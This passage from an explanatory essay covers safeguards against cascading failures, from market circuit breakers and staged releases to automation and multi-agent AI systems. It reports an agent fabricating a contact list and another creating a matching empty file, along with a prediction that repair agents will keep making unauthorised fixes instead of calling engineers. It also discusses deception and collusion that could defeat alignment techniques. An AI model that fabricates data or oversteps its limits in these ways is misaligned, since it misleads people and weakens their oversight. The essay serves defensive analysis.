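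The design of China's circuit breaker probably made the problem worse, because after the first halt traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. US exchanges had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997, their circuit breaker halted trading after a fall of 4.54%, and a second halt closed the market for the day less than half an hour after it had reopened. The exchanges later raised the first trigger to 10%, which was too high to halt trading during the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9%.

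Chen recommends setting the trigger in proportion to a market's usual price movements. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25%, a fall of 5% or more happens about once in 126 years. With a standard deviation of 2.5%, it happens five or six times a year. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but a trigger that is sensible in one country can still be reached too often in another.

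### A morning of 1,278 halts

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges also began to pause individual securities whose prices moved too far in a few minutes. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 such halts on 24 August 2015. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders profit from any gap. That morning, many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, partly because of precautions against a disorderly start, so traders couldn't tell what the funds' holdings were worth. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though those shares had opened on time.

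The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds. Exchanges paused trading in 90 of them, including 50 that were paused more than four times and one that was paused 11 times. Three of the funds tracked the S&P 500. Two of these stayed close to the price of the futures, and the gaps between their buying and selling prices were about six times the usual size. Between its two halts, the third fund's gap exceeded 250 times the average. The halts may have driven traders away from that fund, or it may already have been in trouble. The analysis wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

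The market-wide breaker never tripped. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of an SEC staff study that gives the likely reason. The official index took prices from each share's home exchange, so it still used Friday's close for shares that hadn't opened there. It showed a fall of 5.2% when the largest fund tracking it had fallen 7.8%. The careful opening, itself a precaution, had given the breaker out-of-date prices.

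ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* attributed part of the trouble to exchanges' lack of common rules for reopening a security after a halt. The exchanges later agreed on changes, which one commenter quoted in the Federal Register (2017) expected to make repeat halts less likely. Safeguards can also interact with each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, in a small group of Chinese stocks, the pull of single-stock price ceilings grew up to sixfold as the market neared the threshold for its market-wide circuit breaker.

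### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit how many machines receive a flawed change by installing it on a few first. If CrowdStrike had sent its July 2024 update to 1% of computers and waited, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since started releasing updates of this kind in stages.

Releasing a change in stages works only if the flaw appears in the first stage. A flaw that affects one machine in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among the first 1,000. Other flaws don't appear until something else changes. In May 2025, Google released new code region by region for the system that checks requests to its cloud services. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was in force, and no such policy was in force during the release. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world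 within seconds instead of in stages, and the program crashed everywhere.

Engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and used a prepared switch to disable the faulty part. But in one of the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded a database, and recovery there took more than two and a half hours. Rollback can also make a failure worse if the old state is unsafe. At Knight Capital, removing the new code reactivated an older fault.

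### Handing control to people

When automatic safeguards fail, the last resort is usually a person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes people worse at stepping in. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because automation removes the practice that maintains them.

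An operator also needs time to understand the state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Operators don't have that time in an emergency, when they need more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong. The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. The last irony Bainbridge describes is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

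Later measurements mostly support her. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the drop.

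Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If this holds elsewhere, operators need to practise working out what has gone wrong as well as using the physical controls.

Some people may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without.

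Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes that AI agents respond first to software faults and call the on-call engineer only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases. But he worries that in some incidents an agent will try a repair instead of calling anyone, make the fault worse and try again. The engineer who eventually steps in has to deal with both a fault that was already too hard for the agent and the effects of its repairs. The agent may also still be making changes that interfere with the engineer's work.

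Hochstein's claim is a prediction, and he gives no example of such an incident. But the AWS outage of October 2025 included a simpler version, in which engineers had to switch off an automatic failover that kept removing healthy capacity. An agent can take many more kinds of action than a failover program, so its effects will be harder to reconstruct. If agents handle routine faults well, engineers will get less practice for unusual ones, as Bainbridge would have expected. Companies could reduce the danger by limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt before it has to call someone.

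### Stopping errors between AI agents

For errors that pass between agents as text, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a defence that tracks where each claim came from. It starts from a model of how a false claim spreads. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent's message in one round, and δ the chance that an agent holding it drops it. While few agents hold the claim, the number holding it is multiplied each round by about

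1 − δ + βρ

where ρ measures how densely the agents read one another. The error grows if βρ is greater than δ. In a group of five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. The researchers' fitted values for groups connected in this way were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, which would multiply the error by about 2.5 per round. With so little self-correction, β would have to fall below 0.6% to stop the growth, so a good defence should also make agents correct themselves more often.

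The defence intercepts every message and splits it into individual claims. It passes on claims that follow from ones already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, it blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. The fastest mode adds a warning to claims it can't settle and forwards them, while the strictest mode checks all such claims against outside evidence.

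Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in each run and recorded whether it reached the final result.

| Defence | Runs without the error in the result | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| A guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim tracking, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
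| Claim tracking, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The guard that checked whole messages kept out most errors, largely by preventing the agents from finishing. Claim tracking did far better, averaging 89% success, but in one setting its fastest mode succeeded only 58% of the time. Detecting errors without blocking or returning them barely helped, as the system succeeded in 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defence.

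The defence in these tests also used a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company may have nothing similar for the facts that matter to it, such as the amount on a particular invoice.

Reid and colleagues also recommend simpler controls. Agents should hand over work in forms with named fields, so that the next agent stops when a value is missing instead of guessing. Operators should save checkpoints they can return to, cap the number of helper agents and their use of resources, and make sure that shutting down an agent also shuts down its helpers.

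In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. When asked to look up the list, a Claude model created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake, but a label recording who had made the file, and from what, could have exposed it.

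### Layers that fail together

Designers often stack several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. This works only to the extent that the safeguards fail in different conditions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail at once in one of every 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single safeguard. Even a small overlap in the conditions that make them fail removes most of the benefit, as it does for spare systems that share a cause of failure.

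Programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million tests. Programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because the same parts of the problem were hard for all the programmers.

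Dung and Mai ask the same question about seven techniques for aligning AI. They judge each against seven conditions that might defeat it, such as a sudden jump in AI capability, early deception by the model, or collusion between AI systems. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training. One rewards a model according to people's ratings, another uses ratings from an AI, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. According to their table, five of the seven conditions could defeat training on human ratings alone, and the same five could defeat all three techniques used together.

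Two safeguards work better together when they fail under different conditions, as debate and representation engineering mostly do. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a judge, which may expose deception. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the patterns inside a model that are associated with traits such as honesty. It is vulnerable to early deception, but not to most of the conditions that threaten debate. The only condition neither covers is when a model behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations.

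The table is based on two researchers' reasoning, which they call exploratory, not on experiments. A technique that isn't vulnerable to a condition may still fail for other reasons, and nobody had shown that debate works in a leading model. But the comparison is a good reason to check whether any new layer would still work when the existing ones fail, as well as how often it fails by itself.

### What safeguards cost

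Spare capacity and diverse designs are expensive even when nothing fails. A second design needs its own staff and tests, and will have its own bugs. Checking AI agents costs money too. The strictest form of claim tracking raised the share of error-free results from 89% to 94%, but used 2.7 times as many tokens as the fastest form. That may be worthwhile for payments but probably not for meeting notes. Dung and Mai call the cost of making AI safe a "safety tax", and warn that competing companies may refuse to accept a high one. Two of the techniques that look strongest in their table also have the highest tax.

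Other safeguards cause delays. A staged release leaves the last customers exposed to a known security flaw for longer, and a compartment can't quickly get help from outside. Trading halts delay people who have good reasons to trade. Halts also have to reach every connected market. In March 2020, the futures exchange halted trading manually about a minute after each circuit breaker tripped, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes.

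Because cascades are rare, even an accurate automatic halt can trip wrongly far more often than it catches a cascade. If a cascade occurs in one hour out of 10,000, a halt that catches 99% of cascades and trips wrongly in 1% of quiet hours will trip wrongly about 100 times for each cascade it catches. It is worth having only if a cascade does more damage than 100 needless halts. A 15-minute pause in share trading could easily meet that test, but a safeguard that cuts off a city's electricity is much less likely to.

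People also stop paying attention to frequent alarms. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many agent actions each person has to review, and slowing the agents down when their actions exceed that limit. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Automatic rules could approve small, reversible actions, leaving people more time to review irreversible ones.
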